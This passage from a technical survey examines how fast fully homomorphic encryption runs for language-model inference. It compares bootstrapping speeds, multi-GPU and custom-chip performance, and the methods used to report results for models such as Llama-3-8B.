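Part of this gain comes from hardware, since the early tests used a single processor thread, but software also matters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap on one H100. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 368 milliseconds, almost twenty times as long, on the same type of processor with an older software library.

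| Source | Hardware | Parameters and result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | One processor thread | 16,384 slots, 18.6 bits of precision, 172 bits of modulus left, below 80-bit security | 158 s |
| Bossuat and colleagues, 2021 | One processor thread | 32,768 slots, 19.1 bits of precision, 505 bits of modulus left, 128-bit security | 18 s |
| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | One H100 | 16,384 slots, 13 levels left | 368 ms |
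| Jayashankar and colleagues, September 2026 | One B200 | Polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, about 20 bits of precision, 18 levels of 28 bits left | 14.5 ms |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, September 2026 | Eight B200s | The same | 7.5 ms |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | One H100 | Polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, a scale of 2⁴⁰ | 18.8 ms |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Eight H100s | The same | 11.5 ms |
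| Agulló-Domingo and colleagues, November 2026 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 slots, 7.4 bits of precision, one level left | 4.8 ms |

The last row is the fastest but the least useful for a language model. Its 7.4 bits of precision correspond to an error of about one part in 170, and in Park and colleagues' simulations even errors of one part in 512 made Llama-3-8B noticeably worse. With only one level left, the ciphertext would also need another bootstrap almost immediately. CryptoLab, a Korean encryption company, advertises bootstrapping 32,768 slots at 19 bits of precision in 6.97 milliseconds on a consumer card, but Agulló-Domingo and colleagues point out that it has disclosed no details of the method.

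### Why eight processors help so little

Eight H100s refresh a ciphertext only 1.63 times as fast as one, and eight B200s 1.93 times as fast as one.

Some of the work in a bootstrap is easy to split across processors. A computer stores a 1,400-bit coefficient as its remainders after division by several dozen primes. For example, with the primes 7, 11 and 13, 201 is stored as 5, 3 and 6. Additions and multiplications work on each remainder separately, so each processor can take a share of the primes.

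But every rotation and every ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication includes a key switch, which converts the coefficients to a different set of primes. This conversion needs all the remainders together, so the processors have to stop and exchange data dozens of times within a few milliseconds. You et al. found that waiting for data took about a quarter of the time on eight H100s. Without that wait, the bootstrap would still take more than 8 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 if the 18.8 milliseconds of work were split perfectly among the eight GPUs. The steps also depend on one another, and each is too short to keep eight processors busy.

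Slower connections between the processors make this worse. On a machine with eight RTX 4090 cards, the planning software in *TurboFHE* assigned the bootstrap to a single card, because splitting it across several would have taken longer.

Giving each processor its own ciphertext to refresh is more efficient. This works well for a long prompt, whose data fill many ciphertexts. You et al. cut the time to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B from 94.5 seconds on one H100 to 25.3 seconds on eight, a speed-up of 3.7. The speed-up fell short of eightfold partly because softmax and normalisation need several bootstraps that must run one after another, however many processors are available.

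### Deciding where to refresh

The simplest rule is to bootstrap a ciphertext when it runs out of levels, but by then there may be more ciphertexts to refresh. In Llama-3-8B's feed-forward network, which uses about 9 levels, the data for 128 tokens fill 16 ciphertexts before the expansion and 56 after it. Refreshing the 16 ciphertexts first can provide enough levels for the whole network, while waiting may mean having to refresh 56 partway through.

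Compilers can automatically search for good places to refresh ciphertexts. Kanpak and Unat describe several such compilers, including DaCapo, which searches a fixed-size program before it runs. HALO also handles loops, provided every iteration uses the same levels. Neither suits a model that generates text, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones, so the program grows with every iteration.

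Kanpak and Unat instead use one rule for the whole run. Each stage of the model needs a known number of levels, and the computer refreshes a ciphertext at the start of a stage only if it has fewer than that. Because an encrypted program never makes decisions based on the data, the programmer can work out every level in advance. For nanoGPT, a very small model with six layers, the number of bootstraps needed to process a prompt is

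48·C·n + 305·C + 34,

where n is the number of tokens and C the number of ciphertexts that hold their data. For 32 tokens in two ciphertexts this gives 3,716, exactly the number they counted in the run.

Knowing the schedule in advance also makes it possible to identify unnecessary bootstraps. Kanpak and Unat tested this on GPT-2 small, an older model with about 124 million weights.

| Change, added one after another | Bootstraps per generated token | Time per token |
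|---|---|---|
| None | 11,751 | 4,715 s |
| Skip results that never reach the output | 10,023 | 4,059 s |
| Pack several nearly empty ciphertexts into one before refreshing | 2,535 | 1,331 s |
| Keep earlier keys and values in an encrypted KV cache | 1,072 | 544 s |

Packing helps because a ciphertext of attention weights may contain only a few dozen different numbers, each repeated in many slots. Refreshing many numbers together takes far less time than refreshing them in separate ciphertexts. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues refreshed 64 slots in 3.1 milliseconds and 32,768 slots in 6.1 milliseconds, about twice the time for 512 times as many numbers.

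Encrypting the model's weights would hardly change the number of bootstraps. The weights never run out of levels, because the computer starts from the same stored ciphertexts for every token. Multiplying by an encrypted weight uses one level, as multiplying by a plaintext weight usually does.

### Doing other work during the refresh

The third step of a bootstrap only needs a function with period q, and a sine is the simplest choice. A sum of several sines and cosines can approximate an activation function such as GELU within each period, and it removes the unwanted multiples of q just as well. Applying the activation during the bootstrap in this way is called functional bootstrapping.

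Computing an activation function during a refresh adds little time. On an RTX PRO 6000, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues needed 4.8 milliseconds for a plain refresh of 16,384 slots and 5.6 milliseconds for one that also computed GELU. For exact six-bit lookup tables on an RTX 4090, their method took 31 milliseconds to process 32,768 numbers, while the TFHE library took 16 milliseconds to process one number.

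Functional bootstrapping also allows a different design for the whole model. Most systems use large ciphertexts with many levels so that they can bootstrap rarely. Xiao and colleagues use smaller ciphertexts with few levels and bootstrap often, but each bootstrap also computes the nonlinear functions and multiplies by the weights. Moving slots back to coefficients is already a matrix product, so the programmer can multiply that matrix by a weight matrix in advance and apply both at once. This nearly halved the running time and reduced the data that the user and the server exchange from 48.3 MB to 16.1 MB.

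The method works best when the weights are in plaintext. A developer with secret weights could combine the two matrices before encrypting them, but the step would then become a ciphertext-ciphertext product and require loading a large encrypted matrix for every bootstrap.

### How much of the running time goes into bootstrapping

Multiplying the number of bootstraps by the time one takes gives a rough estimate of how much of a run on a single processor is spent on bootstrapping. This assumes that a bootstrap takes as long within the model as it does on its own.

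| Run | Bootstraps | Time for all of them | Whole run | Share | Speed-up if bootstrapping took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens, one B200 (Jayashankar and colleagues) | 997 | 14.5 s | 28.3 s | 51% | 2.0 times |
| Llama-3-8B, prompt of 128 tokens, one B200 (Jayashankar and colleagues) | 5,890 | 85 s | 241 s | 35% | 1.5 times |
| GPT-2 small, one generated token, one H100 (Kanpak and Unat) | 1,072 | 395 s | 544 s | 73% | 3.6 times |

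Bootstrapping takes the largest share of the runtime where each bootstrap is slowest. If Kanpak and Unat's 1,072 bootstraps took 18.8 milliseconds each, they would take 20 seconds in total, and the other 149 seconds would make up most of the runtime. In Llama-3-8B, bootstrapping already takes less than half the runtime, so a prompt would still take more than two and a half minutes on one B200 even if bootstrapping were instant. Faster bootstrapping alone can't make encrypted language models fast, because the matrix products and polynomial evaluations also take too long.

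### A time budget for one layer

Suppose a system produces 1.7 tokens a second through 32 layers, the rate published for Bel-0. If these tokens belong to a single answer, the system has to finish each one before it can start the next, so each token takes 588 milliseconds and each layer

588 / 32 ≈ 18 ms.

That is about as long as one bootstrap takes on an H100, or two and a half on eight B200s. A layer that uses at least 23 levels needs an average of 1.3 bootstraps in a row if each leaves 18 levels, and 1.8 if each leaves 13. At 7.5 milliseconds each on the B200s, these bootstraps take 10 to 13 milliseconds, which leaves 5 to 8 for all the layer's matrix products and polynomials.

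Kanpak and Unat project that their layout needs 4,260 bootstraps, or 133 per layer, to generate one token with Llama-3-8B. Even at 18.8 milliseconds each, running these one after another would take 2.5 seconds per layer on one H100. A system that finishes a layer in 18 milliseconds has to pack the token into far fewer ciphertexts or refresh many of them at once.

A tenfold increase, to 17 tokens a second, would leave 1.8 milliseconds per layer. No bootstrap on existing hardware is that fast, not even the one with 7.4 bits of precision. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite a simulated time of 0.9 milliseconds for a specialised chip that nobody has built commercially, and at that speed two bootstraps would take all the time available for a layer.

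Adding processors would not close this gap, because they shorten a single bootstrap only slightly. A faster answer would need a quicker bootstrap, a model that uses fewer levels per layer, or more work inside each bootstrap, as in Xiao and colleagues' design. Serving more users is easier, because one token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. A single bootstrap could therefore refresh tokens for eight users at once, but they would all have to encrypt under the same key, such as a joint key held by several keyholders.

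## Choosing the hardware

Better software and faster processors have made bootstrapping about a thousand times faster since 2021. The further speedup that hardware can provide depends on what slows current machines down.

### What the machine spends its time on

Each polynomial has 65,536 coefficients, which are stored as remainders modulo several dozen primes. The remainders for one prime form a limb, which takes up a quarter of a megabyte at 32 bits per number. A ciphertext with 48 primes has two polynomials of 48 limbs each, about 25 MB in total.

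Multiplying two limbs by the schoolbook method would take more than four billion multiplications, because every coefficient of one must be multiplied by every coefficient of the other. The number-theoretic transform (NTT), a Fourier transform for arithmetic modulo a prime, avoids this by replacing the coefficients with the polynomial's values at certain points. To multiply 1 + 2x by 3 + x modulo 17, for example, the computer can evaluate both at 1, 4, 16 and 13. The values of 1 + 2x are 3, 9, 16 and 10, and those of 3 + x are 4, 7, 2 and 16. Multiplying these values pairwise gives 12, 12, 15 and 7, which are the values of the correct product, 3 + 7x + 2x², at the same points. The inverse transform then recovers its coefficients.

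The transform is fast because most of the computation is shared between points. In each of 16 rounds, the computer pairs up the numbers and replaces each pair, x and y, with x + w·y and x − w·y, where w is a constant known in advance. One limb needs 524,288 of these steps, called butterflies. Each butterfly contains a multiplication modulo a prime, and finding the remainder would normally take a slow division. Libraries therefore use Montgomery's method, which replaces the division with two more multiplications and a subtraction.

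Key switching also needs basis conversion, which works out a number's remainder for a new prime from the remainders the computer already has. In the earlier example, the remainders of 201 for the primes 7, 11 and 13 were 5, 3 and 6. To find the remainder modulo 17, the computer first multiplies each of these by a fixed constant, which gives 4, 1 and 7 (modulo 7, 11 and 13). It then computes

4·143 + 1·91 + 7·77 = 1202,

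where 143 is 11·13, 91 is 7·13 and 77 is 7·11. The result is 201 plus an extra 1001, the product of the three primes, which key switching can tolerate. With dozens of old and new primes and 65,536 coefficients, these sums amount to a large matrix product.

*Cheddar* (Kim, Choi and Ahn, 2024), a paper on a CKKS library for graphics processors (GPUs), identifies the heaviest computation as an inverse transform followed by a basis conversion and another transform. This sequence accounts for nearly all the transforms and conversions in a CKKS program. The remaining operations are additions, position-by-position multiplications and the reshuffling of numbers during a rotation. They do very little arithmetic on each number, so they spend most of their running time fetching and storing data.

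### Why memory is the bottleneck

In *Theodosian*, Choi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the arithmetic contributes to running time on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. When they deleted the useful calculations from the transforms and basis conversions, the programs ran only 7 to 20% faster.

The reason is the way a GPU stores data. It runs a calculation as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which can keep its working data in a small, fast memory next to the processing units. On this card that memory holds at most 100 KB, but a limb takes up 256 KB, so a single transform needs two kernels. The first passes its results to the second through a slower 98 MB cache that the whole chip shares. Anything that doesn't fit in the cache has to come from the card's main memory, which is slower again.

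With 48 limbs, one key switch moves 786 MB through the shared cache to convert a polynomial of about 12 MB. Up to 135 MB of this, mostly the evaluation key, has to come from main memory. A whole bootstrap moves 53 GB. At the cache's top speed of about 6 TB per second, that takes 8.8 milliseconds even if the arithmetic takes no time.

The Cheddar library took 22.1 milliseconds for this bootstrap, and Choi and colleagues reduced it to 15.2. They kept more intermediate results in the shared cache and ran steps that wait for main memory alongside steps that wait for the cache. They also sent the GPU its whole schedule at once, because Cheddar launches 1,543 kernels per bootstrap and each launch takes 2 to 5 microseconds, a long time for kernels that run for only a few microseconds. Further tuning could make the bootstrap at most 1.73 times faster. Any speedup beyond that requires moving less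 data or using faster memory. Choi and colleagues also used recent improvements to the algorithm to reduce memory traffic to 44 GB, and the bootstrap then took 12.8 milliseconds.

*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that a Fourier transform of n numbers needs only about n·√(log n) operations instead of n·log n. The proof uses a standard model that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Even if the result carries over to arithmetic modulo a prime, it would hardly speed up a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for data.

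A GPU's arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide for a buyer. According to You and colleagues, the RTX 5090 performs about three times as many integer operations per second as an H100, a data-centre processor, but its main memory is only about half as fast. The two took almost the same time to run a bootstrap. The H100 was about 1.2 times as fast on BERT-Base, mainly because it read the large evaluation keys and constants more quickly. But on Llama-3-8B, the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, slightly outperformed the H100. Memory capacity also matters, because the evaluation keys for a machine-learning program typically take 10 to 50 GB, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

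### Better software for GPUs

Much of the recent progress has come from software that moves less data. Kim and colleagues switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. GPUs calculate with 32-bit numbers and need several operations to do one 64-bit operation. Earlier libraries used 64 bits because cryptographers thought CKKS needed large primes for high precision. Newer methods get the same precision from two small primes whose product is close to the scale.

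Cheddar also fuses kernels. For instance, one kernel can do both a transform and the addition that follows it, so the intermediate result doesn't have to go to the shared cache and back. Fusion and other improvements made standard workloads run 2.9 to 25.6 times as fast as on earlier GPU software.

Kim and colleagues wrote their fused kernels by hand, which is impractical for a language model with many different functions. Cerium, a framework by Jayashankar and colleagues, has a compiler that fuses kernels automatically. It merges independent operations of the same type, so each launch gives the GPU more work. It also merges operations that depend on one another, so the results stay inside the processing unit. A bootstrap then needs 472 kernels instead of about 1,500 and runs 3.3 times as fast as without any fusion. In one test, however, too much fusion halved the speed because the very large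 kernels ran out of space for their intermediate results.

The compiler also plans memory use. Because the program's steps never vary, the compiler can work out in advance when each intermediate result is last used, and reuse its space after that. Allocating memory during the run instead made a bootstrap 2.3 times slower. The weights of Llama-3-8B are a bigger problem, because they take up 982 GB even after compression. They stay in the server's ordinary memory, and the software copies each layer's weights to the GPU shortly before using them. With all this planning, the model ran 12 times faster than with the GPU's automatic memory system.

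### Dividing the work among several GPUs

As with bootstrapping, the GPUs can either work on different ciphertexts or each take some of the limbs of every ciphertext. Splitting by ciphertext needs less communication but may repeat some calculations on several GPUs.

With Cerium, the programmer chooses how to split each part of the model. TurboFHE, the framework by You and colleagues, automates this choice. It measures how long each piece of the program and each transfer takes on the actual machine, then searches for the plan with the shortest predicted time. For one layer of Llama-3-8B on eight GPUs, the search took about three minutes. The plan can leave some GPUs unused. For a single bootstrap on a machine with eight RTX 5090 cards, it used only two.

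You et al. tested both frameworks on Cerium's own Llama program. Cerium's hand-written plan left one of the eight GPUs waiting for 54% of the run, while TurboFHE's automatic plan left each GPU waiting for 11 to 23%. Cerium also sends many results to every GPU, whereas TurboFHE sends them only to the GPUs that need them. Together, these differences made TurboFHE's run 1.1 times as fast as Cerium's.

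The table shows how much faster each program runs on several H100s than on one.

| Program | Two GPUs | Four GPUs | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, Cerium | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Bootstrap, TurboFHE | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| BERT-Base, Cerium | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 3.4 times |
| BERT-Base, TurboFHE | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Llama-3-8B prompt, Cerium | 1.8 times | 4.0 times | 6.0 times |
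| Llama-3-8B prompt, TurboFHE | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 3.7 times |

Cerium seems to scale better mainly because it starts from slower programs. For Llama-3-8B, You and colleagues used the more efficient method of Park and colleagues, which takes a quarter as long as Cerium's program on one H100. That method has less work to divide among GPUs, so the steps that must run one after another take up more of the total time. On eight GPUs, it still finishes well ahead of Cerium's program. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's program in TurboFHE, one layer ran 6.2 times as fast on eight H100s as on one.

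### Using Google's AI chips

Google's TPUs are chips for training and running AI models. They are very good at multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, but FHE needs exact products of 32-bit numbers modulo a prime. *Leveraging ASIC AI Chips for Homomorphic Encryption* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient way to build these 32-bit products from 8-bit ones.

The idea also works with decimal digits. Suppose a chip can multiply only single digits and has to compute 47·86 modulo 97, where 86 is a known constant, like the w in a butterfly. The programmer works out in advance that 10·86 = 860 leaves a remainder of 84. So 47·86 has the same remainder as 4·84 + 7·86. The chip can compute the tens and units of this sum separately, using only single-digit products:

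tens: 4·8 + 7·8 = 88
units: 4·4 + 7·6 = 58

The total is 880 + 58 = 938, which is 65 modulo 97, the correct answer. The digits of 84 and 86 form a small matrix with no zeros, so the matrix unit no longer wastes time multiplying by zero, as it did with earlier methods.

TPUs are also slow at rearranging individual numbers, because they move data in blocks of 4 KB. Tong and colleagues therefore rearrange the constants before the run, so that the software doesn't have to rearrange the data during it. On a TPU v6e, their software computed up to 1.43 times as many transforms per second as the best earlier result on an A100, an older NVIDIA processor. For basic FHE operations, it did 1.15 times as much work per watt as Cheddar on a GPU. The software has so far run only separate operations, not a whole language model.

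### Chips that exist only in simulation

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several chips designed only for FHE. They estimate the chips' speed by simulation, without manufacturing them.

| Design | Year | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2021 | A programmable chip for FHE |
| CraterLake | 2022 | Calculations of unlimited length |
| BTS | 2022 | Fast bootstrapping |
| ARK | 2022 | Generating some data on the chip and reusing keys between operations |
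| SHARP | 2023 | Smaller numbers, to save space and energy |
| Cinnamon | 2025 | Several chips working together |
| FAST | 2025 | Adjustable number sizes, with a bootstrap in 1.38 milliseconds |

These designs owe much of their speed to memory. Choi and colleagues report that such proposals typically assume 180 to 512 MB of on-chip memory, enough to hold both the evaluation key and the intermediate results of a key switch. FAST's memory would also deliver data more than ten times as fast as a current GPU's shared cache. A GPU can't easily match that speed, because any of its processing units may need any part of the cache at any time. An FHE chip can divide its memory among the processing units, since the programmer knows in advance which unit will need which data. *ARK* (2022) reduces memory traffic, as its full title indicates, by generating data at runtime and reusing keys between operations.

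Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200s, newer NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, with the simulated speeds of three designs. On average, the GPUs nearly matched CraterLake, which was 1.06 times as fast. ARK was 2.3 times as fast as the GPUs, and Cinnamon was 3.0 times as fast with four chips and 4.4 times with eight.

This compares eight GPUs with a single CraterLake or ARK chip, but eight B200s would complete more requests per hour than either chip if each GPU handled a separate request. The results for CraterLake and ARK come from two small workloads, a bootstrap and the image classifier ResNet-20. Eight B200s working together run these only 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as one, so a single B200 would be about half as fast as CraterLake and about a quarter as fast as ARK.

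### Chips that have been built

The best-funded effort to build such chips is DPRIVE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA (2021) announced four research teams, led by Galois, Duality, SRI and Intel. The goal, according to DOT&E's *DPRIVE* (2023), a Pentagon summary of the programme, is for encrypted computations to take no more than ten times as long as unencrypted ones. Language models are far from that goal. In Jayashankar and colleagues' tests, one B200 took about 12,000 times as long to process a prompt with Llama-3-8B when the prompt was encrypted.

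Intel demonstrated a working chip, Heracles, in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* describes a liquid-cooled card that has 8,192 parallel arithmetic lanes and draws up to 176 watts. Intel reported that Heracles ran seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon processor.

| Project | Stage | Construction | Published speed and baseline |
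|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles (Intel) | Built and demonstrated | Intel 3 process, 197 mm², 48 GB of fast memory and 64 MB on the chip | 1,074 to 5,547 times a 24-core Xeon, in seven operations |
| BASALISC (Galois, KU Leuven and Niobium) | Design | 12 nm process, 150 mm² | 10,000 times a software reference, with the BGV scheme |
| Presto (Tsinghua University) | Prototype | One chip for several FHE schemes | None for a language model |
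| Belfort | In development | Successor to a prototype on reprogrammable chips | Target of 50 to 200 times the prototype, and up to 2,000 times CPUs |
| Optalysys | In development | Optical processor | No measurements |

The details of BASALISC come from a talk of the same name by Geelen, Van Beirendonck and colleagues (2023). The chip company Niobium was a partner in the design. *Presto* (2025) describes a chip that handles CKKS, TFHE and the whole-number schemes BFV and BGV. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the targets for Belfort's EU-funded chip and puts the slowdown of FHE on ordinary processors at up to 100,000 times. If Belfort's chip reached its target of a 2,000-fold speedup, encrypted computation would still be up to 50 times slower than ordinary computation.

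### Why speed-ups over a CPU mislead

GPUs have achieved speedups similar to the factor of 5,547. A bootstrap that took 18 seconds on one processor thread takes 15.2 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, which is about 1,200 times faster. ResNet-20 took 2,271 seconds in an early CPU implementation, according to Kim and colleagues, and takes 0.47 seconds with Choi and colleagues' software, which is about 4,900 times faster. Some of that gain comes from better algorithms, so a comparison with old or simple CPU software combines the effect of the chip with years of progress in programming.

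The advantage also depends on how many of the Xeon's 24 cores Intel used, which Tom's Hardware doesn't state. If Intel used only one, and the work could be divided evenly among all 24, the advantage would shrink from 5,547 times to about 230, and from 1,074 times to about 45.

Tests of single operations also leave out much of what slows a language model down. Heracles has 64 MB of memory on the chip, less than the RTX 5090's shared cache and far less than the simulated designs. One large evaluation key takes about 115 MB, so it would not fit. The 48 GB on the Heracles card might be barely enough for a language model's evaluation keys, but not for the encoded weights too. Nobody has published a fair test, which would run the same model at the same security level and precision on Heracles and a current GPU, and include the time to load the keys and weights.

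### The case for custom silicon

Jayashankar and colleagues conclude that software can close the gap between GPUs and custom chips. They point out that the simulated designs need advanced manufacturing and expensive memory. GPUs also keep improving, and a new generation may arrive while engineers are still developing an FHE chip. Cerium's bootstrap, for example, takes 34.2 milliseconds on an A100 and 14.5 on a B200. Most of the simulated designs also couldn't run a model as large as Llama-3-8B as they stand, because their fixed schedules require all the data to fit in the chip's own memory.

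The strongest argument for custom chips is energy. Tong and colleagues estimate that a well-designed FHE chip is about 33 times as energy-efficient as a GPU and 3 to 33 times as efficient as a TPU. They attribute the TPU's disadvantage to slow data shuffling, the lack of hardware for suitable primes, and less memory and computing power. Energy use hardly matters for a single demonstration, but for a service that runs around the clock, a thirtyfold saving in electricity could pay for an expensive chip. However, the custom chips in this comparison are mostly simulated, and Tong and colleagues consider the cost of designing and manufacturing them a significant barrier.

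Custom chips could also avoid the limits of GPU memory. Choi and colleagues found little room for improvement on existing GPUs, so a much faster bootstrap would need a different memory design, a better algorithm or both. Bergamaschi argues in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption hits the data movement wall* that even Heracles is close to the practical limit for digital chips. He works for Optalysys, which wants to perform the transforms with light while the data travel between components. This approach addresses the right problem, but he gives no measurements, and a language model would still need somewhere to store its keys and weights.

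Encrypted weights make storage even more important. When the weights are public, a server can send the chip a compact copy and let the chip encode it, but encrypted weights have no such compact form. For a model with 8 billion weights, they take about 400 GB at a 100-bit modulus. Sending them to a single card over its usual connection, at 63 GB per second, would take more than six seconds and would have to be repeated for every token during decoding. Eight H100s could instead keep 50 GB of the weights each and read them in about 15 milliseconds, with 30 GB left on each for evaluation keys and intermediate results. A chip with very fast arithmetic but only 48 GB of memory would be a poor choice unless the owner bought enough of them to hold the whole model.

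## Reading the published results

Speed-ups on single operations are a poor guide to how fast a whole language model runs, so complete runs are better evidence. But researchers measure these runs in different ways. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model and an encrypted prompt of up to 128 tokens, published times to process the prompt range from under five seconds to 27 minutes. Before comparing two such results, a reader should ask:

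- Did the whole model run, or did the researchers add up the times of its parts?
- Did the user encrypt the whole prompt, and did it pass through every layer?
- Does the time cover prefill only, or decoding too?
- Is it the wait for one answer, or an average over a batch?
- Is it the original model or a retrained one, and how did the researchers check its answers?
- How many tokens did it process, at what security level and on what hardware?
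- Were the weights encrypted?

Al Badawi and colleagues want researchers to report their set-ups and results in a common format, which they call the Private LLM Card System.

### Whole runs and added-up parts

Jayashankar and colleagues point out that the whole-model times for two earlier systems, NEXUS and THOR, are estimates made by adding up the times of the components. Such a sum can leave out the time needed to move data between components. In their own Llama-3-8B run, planning memory use in advance cut the time from 3,334 seconds to 275 without changing the arithmetic.

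The NEXUS estimate also covers only eight tokens, so comparing it with a 128-token run means scaling it up. Park and colleagues put NEXUS at 51.84 seconds per token on four A100s, which would be 6,636 seconds for 128 tokens. Jayashankar and colleagues use exactly twice that, 13,271 seconds, and conclude that their own system is 86 times as fast on the same number of A100s. With the lower figure, it would be 43 times as fast.

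Scaling up from a single layer is safer because all the layers have the same design. You et al. measured 10.6 seconds for one layer of Jayashankar et al.'s program on an H100. At that rate, 32 layers would take about 340 seconds, and the whole run took 370.

### Prompts that are only partly encrypted

Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 4,096 tokens, by far the longest input in any of these results, but encrypted only the last 128. They imagine a user who writes a long request in general terms and puts the confidential details at the end. For example, a doctor could send unencrypted treatment guidelines, followed by an encrypted note about the patient.

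The server first processes the 3,968 public tokens in the ordinary way and stores their keys and values unencrypted. It then runs the 128 encrypted tokens through the model. Each of them attends to all the public tokens and to the encrypted ones before it, so attention produces about

128 × 3,968 + 128 × 129 / 2 ≈ 516,000

encrypted scores per head. More than 98% of these scores pair an encrypted token with a public one, so they need only plaintext-ciphertext multiplication. If all 4,096 tokens were encrypted, there would be 8.4 million scores, sixteen times as many, and all of them would need the dearer ciphertext-ciphertext kind. The rest of each layer would also have to process 32 times as many encrypted tokens.

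On eight RTX 4090 cards, the system took 85 seconds for prefill and 33 seconds per output token. These times would be much longer for a fully encrypted prompt of 4,096 tokens. The method is useful when most of a request is harmless to reveal, but the server learns the subject of the request and everything in the public part.

You and colleagues' runs also include two public tokens, but these are the same for every user and reveal nothing about the prompt.

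### Prefill is only the beginning of an answer

Many of the fastest results cover only prefill. Jayashankar and colleagues processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 43 seconds on eight B200s, which is the time to the first token of the answer. They leave the encrypted KV cache, which efficient decoding requires, to future work. Without a cache, each token would take 43 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take 72 minutes.

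To generate 100 tokens, Park and colleagues' system would need 85 seconds for the first and 33 for each of the rest, or 56 minutes in total. Yu and colleagues report that *Cachemir*, which is designed for decoding, takes less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU, so 100 tokens could take up to 2.8 hours. The chatbot Bel-0 produces its first token within five seconds and 1.7 tokens a second after that, so it would take about a minute.

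### Averages, speed-ups and old versions

The average time per image can be much shorter than the time a user waits for a result. CryptoNets, the digit recogniser from 2016, took 250 seconds to classify a batch of 4,096 images, an average of 0.06 seconds per image. Someone with a single image would still have waited 250 seconds, because the method puts the same pixel of all 4,096 images into one ciphertext.

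Using several GPUs shortens the wait but increases total GPU time. In tests by You and colleagues, eight H100s together spent 202 GPU-seconds on a Llama-3-8B prompt, more than twice the 94.5 seconds that one H100 needed.

A speed-up is hard to interpret without the actual running times. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) ran one pass of the older model GPT-2 on a GPU more than 200 times as fast as on their CPU baseline. This shows the advantage of a GPU, but a slow baseline would inflate the speed-up of any GPU program.

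Comparisons also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Park and colleagues compared their system with an early version of *Cerium*, which took 295 seconds on eight H100s. The version Jayashankar and colleagues published in September takes 62 seconds. Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, which now covers Llama-3-8B. The revised version's times, as cited by You and colleagues, are 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 20 seconds on eight.

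### The same model on the same processor

Four results are close enough to compare directly. They all cover prefill of 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B on a single H100.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| THOR's method, as run by Fan and colleagues | 1,652 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 370 s |
| Fan and colleagues | 366 s |
| You and colleagues, using Park and colleagues' method | 94.5 s |

The slowest takes 17 times as long as the fastest, so the choice of method and software can matter more than the number of processors. Fan and colleagues used the same encryption settings for THOR's method and their own, but they had adapted THOR's method from a different model, and its inventors might have made it faster. THOR's original time for BERT-Base, 602 seconds on one A100, fell to 24.6 seconds when You and colleagues ran the published program in their own framework.

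The program from Jayashankar and colleagues took almost exactly the same time per layer in both frameworks on one H100, so the advantage held by You and colleagues comes mostly from the method rather than the framework.

### Checking the answers

A fast encrypted run is useful only if the model still gives the right answers. Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted BERT-Base scored 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as without encryption. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

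Llama-3-8B was tested on multiple-choice questions because standard tests do not fit into 128 tokens. You et al. decrypted the last layer's outputs, which differed from the correct values by about one part in 3,000 overall. Such a small error would rarely change which token scores highest. But over hundreds of generated tokens, a single changed token can change the rest of the answer, and a prefill test cannot detect this.

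### Ten years of results

The table lists the main results by date. None of these systems hides the weights from the server.

| Date | System and model | What it processed | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CryptoNets, digit recogniser | A batch of 4,096 images | One PC | 250 s per batch |
| 2022 | ResNet-20, image classifier | One image | One CPU | 2,271 s |
| 2025 | EncryptedLLM, GPT-2 | One pass through the model | GPU | Over 200 times as fast as a CPU |
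| 2025 | NEXUS, Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens, with component times added up | Four A100s | 52 s per token on average |
| 2025 | MOAI, Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens | One A100 | 225 s |
| 2025 | THOR, BERT-Base | 128 tokens, with component times added up | One A100 | 602 s |
| January 2026 | Park and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 tokens, of which the last 128 were encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for prefill, then 33 s per token |
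| 2026 | Cachemir, Llama-3-8B | Decoding with a KV cache | GPU | Under 100 s per token |
| September 2026 | Fan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Prefill, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s |
| September 2026 | Cerium, Llama-3-8B | Prefill, 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| November 2026 | TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | Prefill, 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| November 2026 | Bel-0, Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt of up to 128 tokens, and the answer | Eight B200s | Up to 5 s for the first token, then 0.6 s per token |

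The early rows are mainly of historical interest. ResNet-20, for instance, now takes 0.3 seconds on eight B200s, with the same 91.4% accuracy as the unencrypted classifier. The figures for NEXUS and MOAI come from Park and colleagues.

The hobby project *fhe-llm-demo* is still the only language model with encrypted weights. It also avoids decoding by producing its whole answer, of up to four words, in one pass.

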